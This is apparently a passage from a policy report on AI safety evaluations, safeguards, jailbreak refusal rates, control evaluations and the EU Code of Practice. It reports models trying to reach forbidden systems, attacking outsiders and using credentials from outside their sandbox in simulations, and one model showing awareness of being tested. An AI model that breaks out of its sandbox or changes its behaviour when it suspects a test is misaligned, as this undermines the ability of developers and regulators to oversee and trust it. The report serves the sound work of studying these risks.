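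Developers and regulators can also treat a failure to rule out danger as enough reason to act. This makes sense when safeguards cost little compared with the harm they would prevent. A $10 million safeguard that would prevent $10 billion of damage from a dangerous model is worth having if the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 0.1%.

Safeguards also hinder people doing useful work. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the number of biology requests it blocked by about 85% because the filters had stopped too many harmless ones. Once every leading model fails a rule-out test, a rule based on that test no longer distinguishes between them. It calls for safeguards but doesn't specify how strong they should be.

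Other researchers want to test safeguards rather than rely on a model's inability to cause harm. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, written around the start of 2025, quotes Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research predicting that arguments based on inability would fail within a year. He was largely right about biology. In 2025, Anthropic couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 needed stronger safeguards, and OpenAI began its precautionary treatment of ChatGPT agent.

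In Redwood's *control evaluations*, evaluators assume that a model is trying to cause harm and test whether the safeguards would stop it. People play the hostile model and suggest ways to beat the monitoring, and evaluators then check whether the model could carry them out. Safeguards against misuse are easier to test directly, because an evaluator can try to get past a filter and stop as soon as the filter fails, without anyone making a weapon.

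OpenAI relied on safeguards when it decided to release Astra, having already concluded that the model was dangerous without them. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get round a model's restrictions, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but if ten different jailbreaks each had an independent 8.5% chance of working, the chance that at least one would work is:

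1 − 0.915^10 ≈ 0.59, or 59%

OpenAI also has filters, monitoring and stricter rules for suspicious accounts, so one successful jailbreak doesn't necessarily lead to an attack. The company would need to test these layers together against skilled people who keep trying.

Tests of whether a model stays within its limits have the same problems as other honeypots. In a test based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach forbidden systems in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. But in AISI's simulation, a pre-release version of Astra tried to attack outsiders in 32% of runs.

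Newer models make these results harder to interpret. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside its sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. It was also more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its real behaviour harder to predict.

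Developers of the most capable models now have little choice but to rely on safeguards. They still need capability tests, because a filter adequate for a model that helps novices may be far too weak for one that can replace experts. Filters on a company's servers also offer no protection once someone has stolen the weights.

### Do the published results support the verdicts?

Critics complain that companies publish many scores without explaining how those scores led to the decision. thezvi agrees that Mythos 5.2 shouldn't have triggered CB-2, but wants to know how high a score would have triggered it. He describes the process as gathering data and then going by "vibes".

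The Mythos 5 results show why outsiders find this frustrating. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the model scored 0.56, compared with 0.221 for the experts. It scored 0.77 and 0.91 on two long virology tasks, and Anthropic considered scores above 0.80 notable. Readers can't tell from these scores whether the model has reached CB-1, let alone CB-2.

Anthropic replies, in effect, that no single score should decide. It treats the automated tests as one indicator among several, and argues that models usually do worse in real work than on well-defined tasks and need skilled users to perform at their best. These points are sensible, and a fixed pass mark on a weak proxy would give false precision. But they also make it easy to explain away an alarming result. Anthropic could still use its judgement while stating beforehand what combination of results would change its mind.

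Outsiders can at least dispute a company's verdict when the company states a number. In June, Anthropic based its verdict on automated AI research partly on AI not having caused a sustained doubling in the company's pace of progress. In November, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, possibly up to 3. The estimate was for a different internal model, but thezvi could use it to argue that Anthropic had no basis for confidence that Mythos 5.2 was below the threshold.

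### What the EU asks for

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. Companies can show that they comply by following the voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Its safety chapter covers loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

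Companies that sign the Code agree to run evaluations at least as good as the state of the art. The Code allows many methods, including question sets, red-teaming, simulations and uplift studies with people, so companies don't have to trigger the target behaviour. Evaluations should have *external validity*, meaning that their results are a good guide to how the model behaves outside the test. Elicitation should match what realistic attackers could achieve and reduce the risk that a model deceives its evaluators. Companies must also bring in qualified independent evaluators, with some exceptions.

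The Code calls for risk modelling as well as test scores, as Touzet and colleagues note. Developers have to estimate, in words or numbers, how likely and how severe the harm would be. They must define levels of risk in advance, explain which are acceptable, and leave a safety margin for weaknesses in their tests. This puts more of the burden of proof on developers, but they still propose what counts as acceptable.

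Touzet and colleagues suggest a stricter arrangement, in which developers model the risks, independent experts audit the work, and regulators compare the result with a limit set beforehand. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also proposed tougher laws in December 2026. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, these would require independent testing and let regulators block a model's release, or even its training or internal use, if they considered the risk unacceptable.
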